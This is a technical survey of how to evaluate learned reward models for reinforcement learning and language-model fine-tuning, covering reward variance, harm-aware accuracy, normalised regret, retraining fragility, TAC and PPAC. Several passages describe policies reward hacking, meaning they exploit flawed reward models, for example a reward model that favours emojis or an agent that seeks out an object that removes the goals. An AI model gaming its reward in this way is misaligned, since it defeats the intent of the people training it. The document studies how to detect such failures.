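Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on their spacing, so a reward model can have high accuracy but low variance, or the reverse. Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy $\pi_0$, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which a given gain in true reward takes arbitrarily long. They also prove that there is an almost wholly inaccurate one with which the same gain takes a time at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y)$, where $y$ is some sufficiently good answer.

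The slow reward model ranks all the answers correctly but gives them nearly the same score. The fast one gives the good answer a score of 1 and the rest scores close to 0, in the reverse of their true order. It therefore ranks only the pairs that include the good answer correctly, which is 0.2% of pairs when there are 1,000 possible answers.

A reward model can train a policy slowly even when its scores have a normal range. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate model could have one very high score, on an answer that the policy is unlikely to produce, and would then train that policy slowly. They don't conclude that accuracy is bad, since accurate models are usually less prone to reward hacking. But at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

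The best choice of reward model depends on the policy, because reward variance does. For example, a reward model might give 1 to one particular good answer and -1 to all others. The variance is then 0.64 for a policy that produces this answer 20% of the time, and 0.000004 for one that produces it once in a million times. A second reward model that rewards a different good answer could have these figures reversed. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that each of two reward models can train some policies much better than the other does, even when all the policies start with the same average true reward.

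The cube-root theorem covers ordinary language models, but these two comparisons assume a separate logit for every answer to every prompt, so what the policy learns about one answer doesn't carry over to similar ones. All three results assume exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps.

### Testing variance on real reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with different reward models. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons ArmoRM had labelled, varying the proportion of answers that came from Pythia rather than UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other language models. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts.

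| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

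Each reward model's scores were normalised to an overall variance of 1 across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts, so the variances in the table are roughly the share of variation between answers to the same prompt. The rest is variation between prompts, which can't guide the policy. Large constants added to the scores, different for each prompt, don't reduce within-prompt accuracy, but after this kind of normalisation they would lower this share and slow training.

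Training on the shrunken true reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on some of the learned rewards even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell. Policies trained on the accurate reward models also reached any given level of true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

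Razin and colleagues attribute the early lead to higher variance, but this may not be the whole explanation. By the covariance formula, the initial rate of improvement is proportional to the correlation times the standard deviation of the scores. The learned reward with the most variance had a standard deviation about 1.6 times that of the true reward, so it would need a correlation of at least 0.64 to produce faster initial improvement than the true reward. If its errors were normally distributed, an accuracy of 66% would correspond to a correlation of only 0.48. Its mistakes may have been mostly on pairs with similar true rewards, which lower accuracy more than correlation, or its preferences may have been easier for the network to learn.

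They ran several variants of the experiment. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the properties of the six reward models and the gains after one epoch. The combined measure averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of answers.

| Starting policy | Variance and gain in learned reward | Variance and gain in true reward | Accuracy on own answers and gain in true reward | Combined measure and gain in true reward |
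|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | -0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Variance predicted the gain in learned reward well but the gain in true reward much less reliably. The combined measure did best in every variant, but the third row shows that it can also fail. The five trained reward models in that row had nearly the same variance, between 0.69 and 0.76, so the combined measure barely distinguished them.

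These numbers are weaker evidence for variance over accuracy than they seem. With Pythia-2.8B, variance and accuracy on Pythia's own answers rank the five trained reward models identically, so either would have predicted the order of their gains equally well. The negative correlation for accuracy comes from the artificial sixth model, which made half of the training prompts nearly useless. It isn't surprising that the policy learned more slowly from it. Razin and colleagues report that changing the share of prompts and the amount of shrinkage made little difference, but a real reward model with high accuracy and low variance would have been more convincing.

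The clearest practical result is that ranking the five trained models by accuracy on UltraFeedback answers nearly reverses their ranking by accuracy on the policy's own answers. The model with the best UltraFeedback accuracy had the lowest variance and the lowest accuracy on Pythia's answers. Models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

### The best reward model depends on the policy

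In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several starting policies with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. The table shows the average gain in true reward over three runs, with standard deviations all below 0.02.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
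|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

The reward models are listed in order of RewardBench score, from 90.9 to 65.4. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced the largest gain for the fine-tuned Llama model and the smallest for the Instruct version of the same model. With GRPO, another common policy gradient method, it no longer produced the largest gain for the fine-tuned Llama model, and all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290.

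Variance alone is a poor way to judge a reward model, as RM-Gemma-2B shows. It had the highest variance for every policy, and policies trained on it made the largest gains in learned reward. The fine-tuned Llama model gained 0.898 in learned reward when trained on it, nearly twice its gain with either GRM model, but its gain in true reward was the smallest across the four reward models. On the policies' own answers, RM-Gemma-2B was 64% to 68% accurate, while the others were at least 70% accurate.

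### When a mediocre answer holds a policy back

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss, Razin and colleagues, shows that training can also stall when the initial variance is high. In their example, a policy has five possible answers to one prompt. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the three bad ones have -1. The policy initially gives the best answer a probability of 5%, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%.

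They compare training on the true reward with training on a learned reward that is wrong about one thing: it gives the mediocre answer a score of -1 too. The average starting score is 0 with the true reward and -0.9 with the learned one, which gives these initial pushes on the logits:

| Answer | Starting probability | Push from the true reward | Push from the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 0.05 | 0.095 |
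| Mediocre | 50% | 0.40 | -0.05 |
| Each bad one | 15% | -0.15 | -0.015 |

Training with the true reward raises the mediocre answer's logit so fast that the best answer's probability falls, even though its logit also rises. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, so the rewards barely vary and learning nearly stops. If the policy gives the mediocre answer 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the reward variance is 0.0004. Only the best answer scores above average under the learned reward, so its probability rises from the start.

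The true reward would score better on the usual measures here. Under the starting policy, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.25 with the true reward, and its variance is 0.19, compared with 0.82 for the true reward. The variance that matters in this example is the variance after some training, which an evaluator can't measure beforehand.

But the benefit comes late. At first, the learned reward makes the policy slightly worse, because some of the probability taken from the mediocre answer goes to the bad ones. Training on the true reward quickly brings the average close to 0.8, so a developer who stops early or would be satisfied with 0.8 is better off with the true reward.

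Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If $p$ is the best answer's starting probability, the time needed to get close to that answer's reward is at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward, and at most a constant times $p^{-1}$ with the learned one. The ratio of these bounds grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but very slowly. Leaving the constants aside, it is still below 3 when $p$ is one in a million. The ratio of the actual times may be larger.

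The theorem also assumes that the policy learns about each answer separately. But in a neural network, making one answer more likely also makes similar ones more likely. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, as a proof with a small gap resembles a complete proof, learning the mediocre answer may help the policy learn the best one. Giving the mediocre answer a low score can then prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one. If the network represents the two answers in opposite ways, the delay gets worse.

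### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to classify errors in a learned reward by their effect on training:

| Error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful | Training can lead to reward hacking |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Usually benign | Training makes the answer less likely anyway |
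| An answer that the policy almost never gives has a wrong score | Benign | It has hardly any influence on training |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Can be beneficial | The policy avoids stalling on it |

The third row has an exception. If the low-scoring answer is the best one, the policy won't learn to give it.

In the earlier example, a flawed output with a probability of one in 10,000 took over a tilted policy. The errors in the fourth row can be benign because policy gradient increases the probability of rare outputs much more slowly at first. But the proof that they are benign requires the output's probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so a rare flawed output with a very high score can still take over if training continues for long enough.

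### Harm-aware accuracy

To classify errors in this way, an evaluator needs the true rewards, but some harmless errors can be recognised without them. Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy. For each of $N$ test prompts $x$, let $y^+$ be the preferred answer, $y_1^-,\ldots,y_K^-$ the rejected ones and $\bar s(x)$ the average score of the policy's own answers, which they estimate from ten samples. Then

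$$\text{HAcc} = \frac1N\sum_{x}\mathbb 1\Big[\max_k \hat r(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{\hat r(x,y^+),\;\bar s(x)\big\}\Big]$$

Ordinary accuracy counts a prompt as correct only when the preferred answer scores above every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since training will discourage those answers. This can be too lenient, because the preferred answer may score even lower than the rejected ones. Training will then discourage it too, which is a serious mistake if it is the best answer available.

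The test used 13 reward models to train four small language models with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. One can calculate from the published results how well each kind of accuracy predicted the gain in true reward, and how much of the best possible gain a developer would have lost by choosing the most accurate reward model.

| Starting policy | Spearman, plain | Spearman, harm-aware | Gain lost, plain | Gain lost, harm-aware |
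|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | -0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | -0.21 | -0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy had a clearly higher correlation for the two Llama models and almost the same correlation for the other two. For Qwen, the two measures were nearly identical because the untuned model's answers scored so low that the rejected answers were rarely below their average. No correlation reached 0.4, and with 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. The choices in the last column also depend heavily on a single reward model, which harm-aware accuracy ranked first for both Llama models and for OLMo. Training with that reward model gave the best results for the Llama models but the third worst for OLMo.

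Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help. The type of prompt seems to matter more. When Shang and colleagues computed the same measures on *RewardBench 2* instead of the training prompts, the correlations with the gain were negative.

Neither plain accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted how badly one reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, would train one of two policies. Its plain accuracy was 82.8%, in the middle of the 13 reward models. It was the best of them for training OLMo, with a gain of 0.281. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered the true reward by 1.945, while each of the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. Harm-aware accuracy takes the policy into account, but it was nearly the same for OLMo (85.4%) and Llama (85.0%).

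### Partial credit

The same reasoning applies when a program checks the answers instead of a reward model. Shang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts that each had two extra instructions a program could check, such as starting the answer with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, probably because it produced too few fully correct answers to learn from. On some other pairs of unequal difficulty, the policy learned both instructions with partial credit but failed to with the all-or-nothing reward, so neither reward is a safe default. When the two instructions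 were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

### The disagreement with reward distances

EPIC, DARD and STARC count a difference between two rewards as an error only if it can change the ranking of policies. Shang and colleagues object that this leaves out how the policy learns, because errors that change the ranking can help training and differences that preserve it can slow training.

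In the example with five answers, the learned reward teaches the best answer faster than the true reward does, despite differing from it. The learned reward rates a policy that always gives the mediocre answer no higher than one that always gives a bad answer, although the policies' true rewards differ by 1.8. If the reference policy chooses all answers equally often, the learned reward's STARC distance from the true reward is 0.82, on a scale where unrelated rewards are 1.41 apart. If regret compares the policies that training has produced by a given time, the learned reward's regret can even be negative.

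A small STARC distance protects against reward hacking whichever algorithm the developer uses. But it doesn't limit how long training takes, and it can't reflect the benefit of an error that happens to help a particular policy get around an obstacle.

The distances are still the safer guide for an evaluator when the true reward is available. Such an error helps only a policy that often gives the mediocre answer and rarely the best one, and only if training lasts long enough. The same low score could harm another policy, or the same policy if the two answers are similar. Someone who knew these conditions in advance could use them to design a better reward, but the possible benefit is hardly a reason to trust a reward model that made the error by accident.

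## Training a policy on the reward, and checks that need no true reward

The surest way to find out what a policy will learn from a reward model is to train a policy on that model and measure the true reward the policy obtains. This requires a training run for each reward model, and the result strictly holds only for the policy, algorithm and environment tested. It also requires a true reward, which most developers don't have, so they have to rely on human judgements of the trained policy or on measures computed from preferences.

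### Putting regret on a scale

To measure regret fairly, the evaluator trains one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with the same algorithm and amount of training. Regret is in the task's own units. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews the measures that robotics researchers use. A common one is relative regret, which is one minus the ratio of the two policies' returns. It needs adjusting when returns can be positive or negative.

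The ratio also depends on where the reward's zero lies. If the two policies earn 90 and 100, relative regret is 10%. If every policy then gets an extra 900 points for turning up, it drops to 1%, although nothing about the policies has changed. Measuring from the starting policy $\pi_0$ avoids this, and gives one minus the share of the possible gain that Wen and colleagues calculated:

$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{G_R(\pi_R)-G_R(\pi_{\hat R})}{G_R(\pi_R)-G_R(\pi_0)}$$

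If the starting policy earns 80 without the bonus, normalised regret is 0.5 with or without the bonus. A value of 0 means training on the learned reward produced as good a policy as training on the true reward, 1 means the policy was no better than the starting one, and anything above 1 means it was worse. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, training on the average-speed proxy gave a normalised regret of 0.16 with the chi-squared penalty and 42 without a penalty.

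Regret can be negative, because $\pi_R$ is only the policy that training found. In the tomato grid, regret was -0.24. When training on the true reward hardly improves the policy, the denominator is close to zero, so the raw returns are more informative.

### Seeds, algorithms and length of training

Two training runs on the same reward can end with very different results. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, train with five random seeds, take five late checkpoints from each run and test each checkpoint on five episodes. That makes 125 episodes per reward, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the margin of error should be calculated from the variation between the five seeds.

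*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses nine seeds, discards the two best and two worst results, and averages the other five. This keeps a single outlier from deciding the comparison. But if a reward produced a disastrous policy in two of the nine runs, the average would not show it, so the worst runs are worth reporting separately.

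How well a reward trains a policy also depends on the algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that people who adjust a reward until training works can overfit it, so it may work with one algorithm and fail with another. To guard against this, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, trained agents with three algorithms, 18 settings of each and ten seeds. That is 540 runs per reward, which is practical in a grid of 16 squares but in few other environments. A developer who has already chosen an algorithm should use the available runs for more seeds.

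The length of training can change how good a reward model looks. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies for longer than they had while learning the reward, the true return improved in a pandemic simulation but got worse in an insulin-dosing one. An evaluator should therefore plot true reward throughout training and train for at least as long as the real run will last.

### When the optimiser is at fault

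High regret can come from a brittle algorithm, poor settings or an unlucky run, even when the reward is good (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*).

An evaluator who has both policies can check for this by computing their returns under the *learned* reward. If the policy trained on the true reward scores higher, the optimiser has failed, because training on the learned reward missed a policy that scores better on it. If the policy trained on the learned reward scores higher but behaves badly, as in the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, the learned reward is wrong. An optimiser can fail because the reward is hard to learn from, for example when its variance is low. Shaping or rescaling the reward may then help where new preference data wouldn't.

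### A reward that is right only along the path taken

Low regret can mislead as well. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states. The true reward ranks them A, B, C, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B:

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 6 |

Either reward trains the agent to go to A, so regret is zero, even though the correlation over the three states is only 0.29. If something later blocks the way to A, an agent retrained on the learned reward will go to C and earn 0 instead of 6. The original test couldn't detect this because neither trained policy had to choose between B and C.

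The error about C was harmless only as long as A scored higher. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a general bound in which underestimates do little damage if at least one nearly optimal choice gets a roughly accurate score, but a single large overestimate can cause high regret.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora show the same problem with a robot car that balances route length against comfort. The user weights both equally, and two estimates put the weights at 40/60 and 60/40. On one trip, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second has 0.52. On a trip to a different destination, the regrets are 0.17 and 0, so the second estimate is better there.

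They then compared randomly drawn weights across many trips and users. The average Spearman correlation between performance in one environment and in another was 0.45 for navigation, 0.76 for a driving simulator and 0.80 for a robot serving drinks. In navigation, individual correlations ranged from -0.55 to 0.97. Random weights are cruder than learned ones, but this spread is a good reason to measure regret in several environments, including some where the best outcome cannot be achieved.

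### Training a fresh agent

In many simulated tasks, the reward model and the policy learn together. The policy acts, someone compares clips of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the new scores. A policy that ends up behaving well has therefore trained on a series of reward models, and the last one alone may not be enough to train a policy to behave as well. The AIRL rewards in the maze experiment failed in this way.

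McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the finished reward model, training a new, randomly initialised agent on it and measuring the true return. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they learned rewards from 2,000 simulated comparisons and varied the original agent's total training from one million to eight million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer training improved the original agent's running, but the new agents did worse.

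They hypothesise that almost all the comparisons from a well-trained agent are between good runs, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour every new agent starts with.

McKinney and colleagues also used a 20-by-20 grid in which the agent should stay in one of two rooms. Here they computed the fresh agent's policy directly instead of training it, so poor optimisation can't explain the results. With a single reward network, some fresh agents did much better than the originals and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. They give no overall failure rate. When they averaged five reward networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original, probably because averaging shrinks the spuriously high scores that a single network gives to unfamiliar states.

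In a smaller grid, training the original agent for longer increased the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, which would suggest worse results from retraining, but the fresh agents didn't do noticeably worse.

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) later found similar failures in simulated walking and running tasks. The researchers learned rewards from expert demonstrations, then retrained agents on those rewards in the same environments. With a standard method, the agents stopped improving well short of the expert, and in one task their return was negative. Retraining worked much better after the researchers averaged several reward networks, kept the runs from all earlier policies as training data and occasionally restarted the policy while learning the reward.

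Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better results with a method that starts from a human-written reward and uses preferences to learn corrections to it. Fresh policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible return in all three environments tested, although returns in the insulin task declined with longer training. The written reward may help by giving sensible scores where there are no comparisons, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

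A retraining failure matters to anyone who plans to reuse the reward model on a new policy. As McKinney and colleagues acknowledge, developers can ignore it if they will deploy the original policy and discard the reward model.

### Asking people about fresh outputs

Without a true reward, the nearest substitute for the regret test is to have people compare the policy's answers before and after training. Both versions answer the same new prompts, and judges pick the better answer without knowing which version wrote it. With 400 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points.

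Regret can't be calculated from a win rate, because nobody has trained a policy on the true reward for comparison. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better or worse each answer is. A policy that makes 60% of answers slightly clearer and 40% dangerous would still win 60% of comparisons, so judges should also flag serious faults.

The same judges can test the reward model by comparing pairs of answers from the trained policy. High-scoring answers deserve extra attention because training pushes the policy towards them. Bai and colleagues (2022), as summarised by McKinney and colleagues, found that their reward model predicted human preferences less well as its scores for the answers rose, though this may be partly because two good answers are harder to tell apart.

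Judgements also go out of date as the policy changes. In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when they stopped collecting human feedback. If new comparisons also go into training the reward model, the evaluator should hold some back for testing.

### Using a stronger reward model as a stand-in

A larger reward model that stands in for human judges, like the one Gao and colleagues used, adds its own errors to the result. With $g$ for its score and $r$ for the true reward,

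$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + \Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[g-r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[g-r]\Big)$$

A constant error in the stand-in cancels when you subtract the score before training from the score after, but an error that training amplifies distorts the measured improvement. Suppose the stand-in and the reward model under test both overrate long answers by one point, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The improvement measured with the stand-in will be 0.6 points too high.

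A reward model's measured accuracy rises when it shares errors with the stand-in for the true reward. Suppose the reward model is right on 80% of pairs and the stand-in on 90%. They agree on 70% of pairs if they never err on the same pair, and on 74% if their errors are independent. If the stand-in errs only where the reward model does, they agree on 90%, which overstates the reward model's accuracy by 10 points. A stand-in with a different base model and different preference data is therefore more useful than a slightly more accurate one from the same family as the reward model. People should still check a sample of the stand-in's judgments on the trained policy's outputs.

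### Inspecting what the reward model responds to

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried to find faults by looking inside the reward model. They used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the score, to guess what the model had learned, then tested the guess on inputs they had edited by hand.

In one grid, the true reward was 1 when the agent reached a goal square and 0 otherwise. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, and the saliency map suggested that the learned reward depended only on whether a goal was visible. Tests on hand-made inputs confirmed this. The learned reward was near 1 when the goal was deleted, and adding a second goal lowered the learned reward for reaching the first to about 0.

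Yet when Michaud and colleagues trained an agent on this reward in a grid with two goals, it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The scores had shifted but still favoured reaching a goal. They note that the reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would go straight for it.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. Removing the display made its output much noisier, but a policy trained on it still earned 58% as much as one trained on the true reward, compared with 41% when the display was present. Saliency maps highlight anything that changes the output, even if the change makes no difference to the best policy. They are useful for finding suspicious features, but the evaluator then has to find out whether a policy can exploit those features.

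Editing inputs works for language models too. An evaluator can pad an answer, change its formatting or translate it, and check whether the score changes when the quality hasn't. Testing harmful answers this way could catch the cat-emoji flaw that Lukas Fluri describes, but only if the evaluator thinks to try emojis.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues propose a measure that needs only a person's ranking of some runs. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is Kendall's correlation, corrected for ties, between that ranking and the ranking by the reward's total return:

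$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, TAC carries the same information as pairwise accuracy on whole runs. As with ERC, the compared runs should start from the same distribution of states.

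The person can also rank gambles, which makes the measure sensitive to the spacing of the rewards. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash. These are in the right order, but a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash averages 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. One of the six pairs is wrong, so TAC is 0.67, whereas it would be 1 without the gamble.

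In a test of TAC, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for an agent that must find food and water. They saw a ranking of 12 runs, supposedly from a domain expert. With only the reward functions and the ranked runs, they chose the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time. When they also saw each reward's TAC, they did so 93% of the time and rated the work much less demanding.

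However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so TAC was comparing each reward with the true one. The study shows that people choose well when they have such a number, but not how well TAC works with a real expert's inconsistent preferences.

The 2026 study comes closer to practice. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and 11 practitioners tuned the reward's eight weights to match those preferences. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen TAC and 20% of the time otherwise. This is thin evidence, because only six practitioners saw TAC and five did not. The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, as it would if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did.

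Muslimani and colleagues also turned TAC into a loss for training reward models. In three simulated tasks, it did as well as the usual loss or better. A reward model trained this way needs testing on preferences that weren't used in training, since a high TAC on the training pairs is no longer independent evidence of its quality.

### The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient

Wang and colleagues object that TAC is too coarse if all the available comparisons are between very good and clearly worse runs. Almost any sensible reward gets those right. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) fills the gap with a series of intermediate policies:

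1. Collect pairs of runs that start in the same state, with the preferred run from an expert policy and the rejected one from a worse policy.
2. Estimate the expert's values, $Q^E(s,a)$, from the preferred runs. This is the true return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the expert continue. An existing imitation algorithm estimates it without seeing the reward.
3. Train a first policy, $\pi_1$, to imitate the rejected runs.
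4. Improve the policy repeatedly by shifting probability towards actions that the expert's values favour:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^E(s,a)/\alpha}$$

5. Keep $K$ policies, spread evenly from worst to best by their estimated value.
6. From each starting state, run every policy several times and rank the policies by their average return under the reward being tested.
7. Compute the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order in which step 4 produced the policies, and average it over the starting states.

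Step 4 uses the same exponential tilt as RLHF, but with the expert's values instead of the scores, and $\alpha$ controls the size of each step. If $K$ is 5 and the reward swaps two neighbouring policies in the ranking, the correlation for that starting state is 0.9.

The tests used HalfCheetah and ten versions of DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. Wang and colleagues built five rewards for each task.

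| Reward | TAC, DoorKey | PPAC, DoorKey | TAC, HalfCheetah | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | -1.00 | -0.94 | -1.00 | -0.93 |

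PPAC separated the rewards that TAC couldn't. It also scored the shaped reward as equivalent to the true one, whereas the estimated STARC distance between the two was large in both tasks. But these were hand-built rewards with known faults, and PPAC was compared with their intended order of quality, not with the returns of policies trained on them. It is not yet known whether PPAC predicts regret for learned reward models.

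The method also assumes that the preferred runs all come from one policy, and that this policy is optimal under the true reward. Preferences between a language model's answers rarely fit these assumptions. The expert's values must also be accurate, which is difficult with few runs.

A step of the series can make the policy worse, although Wang and colleagues state that every step improves it from every state. This can happen because the expert's values rate an action as if the expert took over afterwards. Suppose an agent can cross a narrow bridge for a reward of 10 or take a detour for 8, and falling off the bridge earns 0. The expert never falls, so its values favour the bridge. A clumsy policy that chooses the bridge half the time and falls 99.9% of the time earns about 4.0. After one step with $\alpha=10$, it chooses the bridge 55% of the time, still falls 99.7% of the time and earns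 about 3.6. In such a case PPAC would penalise a correct reward. The true reward's scores of 0.98 and 0.99 suggest that this was rare in the two test tasks, but that check requires knowing the true reward.

Even with a correctly ordered series, PPAC tests the reward only on behaviour between the rejected policy and the expert. The Mirage reward from the maze experiments would probably score close to 1, because none of the intermediate policies would be likely to go near the remote state that it overrates. A person watching a few runs of a policy trained on Mirage would notice the problem.

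## A complete evaluation of three reward models

Suppose a language model can give 100 different answers to one prompt, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. Three reward models score the answer with true reward $k$ as follows:

- Model A gives it $10^k$.
- Model B gives it $k$, except that the worst answer ($k=0$) gets 100.
- Model C gives it $0.01k$ up to $k=49$, and $k$ from there on.

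| Measure | True reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Best-of-4 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| Best-of-16 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 79.8 | 93.6 |
| Best-of-128 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 98.6 |
| Reward variance for a weaker policy | 208 | 0.0002 | 306 | 0.027 |

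The best-of-n rows give the average true reward of the selected answer when the policy produces all 100 answers equally often. The last row is for a weaker policy that gives answers 0 to 49 equal probability and the other 50 a combined probability of one in a million. Variance depends on scale, so that row uses A's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 99.

Anyone choosing by correlation would take B and reject A. That is the worst choice for best-of-128, because A always picks the best answer in the sample and B usually picks the worst of all 100. A and C are both poor choices for training the weaker policy, even though they rank every pair correctly. Correlation indicated that A would be poor for training, but not that A would be good for selection or that C would be poor for training.

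### Correlation and accuracy

Model A's scores are stretched, and its correlation is close to 0.17, the lowest possible for a model that ranks 100 evenly spaced rewards correctly.

B's scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, so they have the same variance as the true rewards, 833.25. Misplacing the worst answer lowers the covariance to 783.75, so the correlation is 783.75 / 833.25 = 0.94. B misorders only the 99 pairs, out of 4,950, that contain the worst answer. For C, the covariance is 1,033 and the standard deviations are 28.9 for the true rewards and 38.5 for C's scores, so the correlation is 1,033 / (28.9 × 38.5) = 0.93.

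### Why more draws ruin model B

With a correct ranking, best-of-n keeps the best of the $n$ answers. All $n$ have true rewards below $m$ with probability $(m/100)^n$, so the average true reward of the selected answer is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{99}\left[1-\left(\frac{m}{100}\right)^n\right]$$

Model B selects the worst answer whenever it is in the sample, which happens with probability $1-0.99^n$. That is 4% for four draws, 15% for 16 and 72% for 128. Otherwise B keeps the best of $n$ draws from the other 99 answers, so its average is

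$$0.99^n\sum_{m=0}^{98}\left[1-\left(\frac{m}{99}\right)^n\right]$$

At $n=128$, the first factor is 0.276 and the sum is 98.6, so the average is their product, 27.2. The average peaks at 81.8 with nine draws. With 68 or more draws, it is below 49.5, the average for an answer picked at random.

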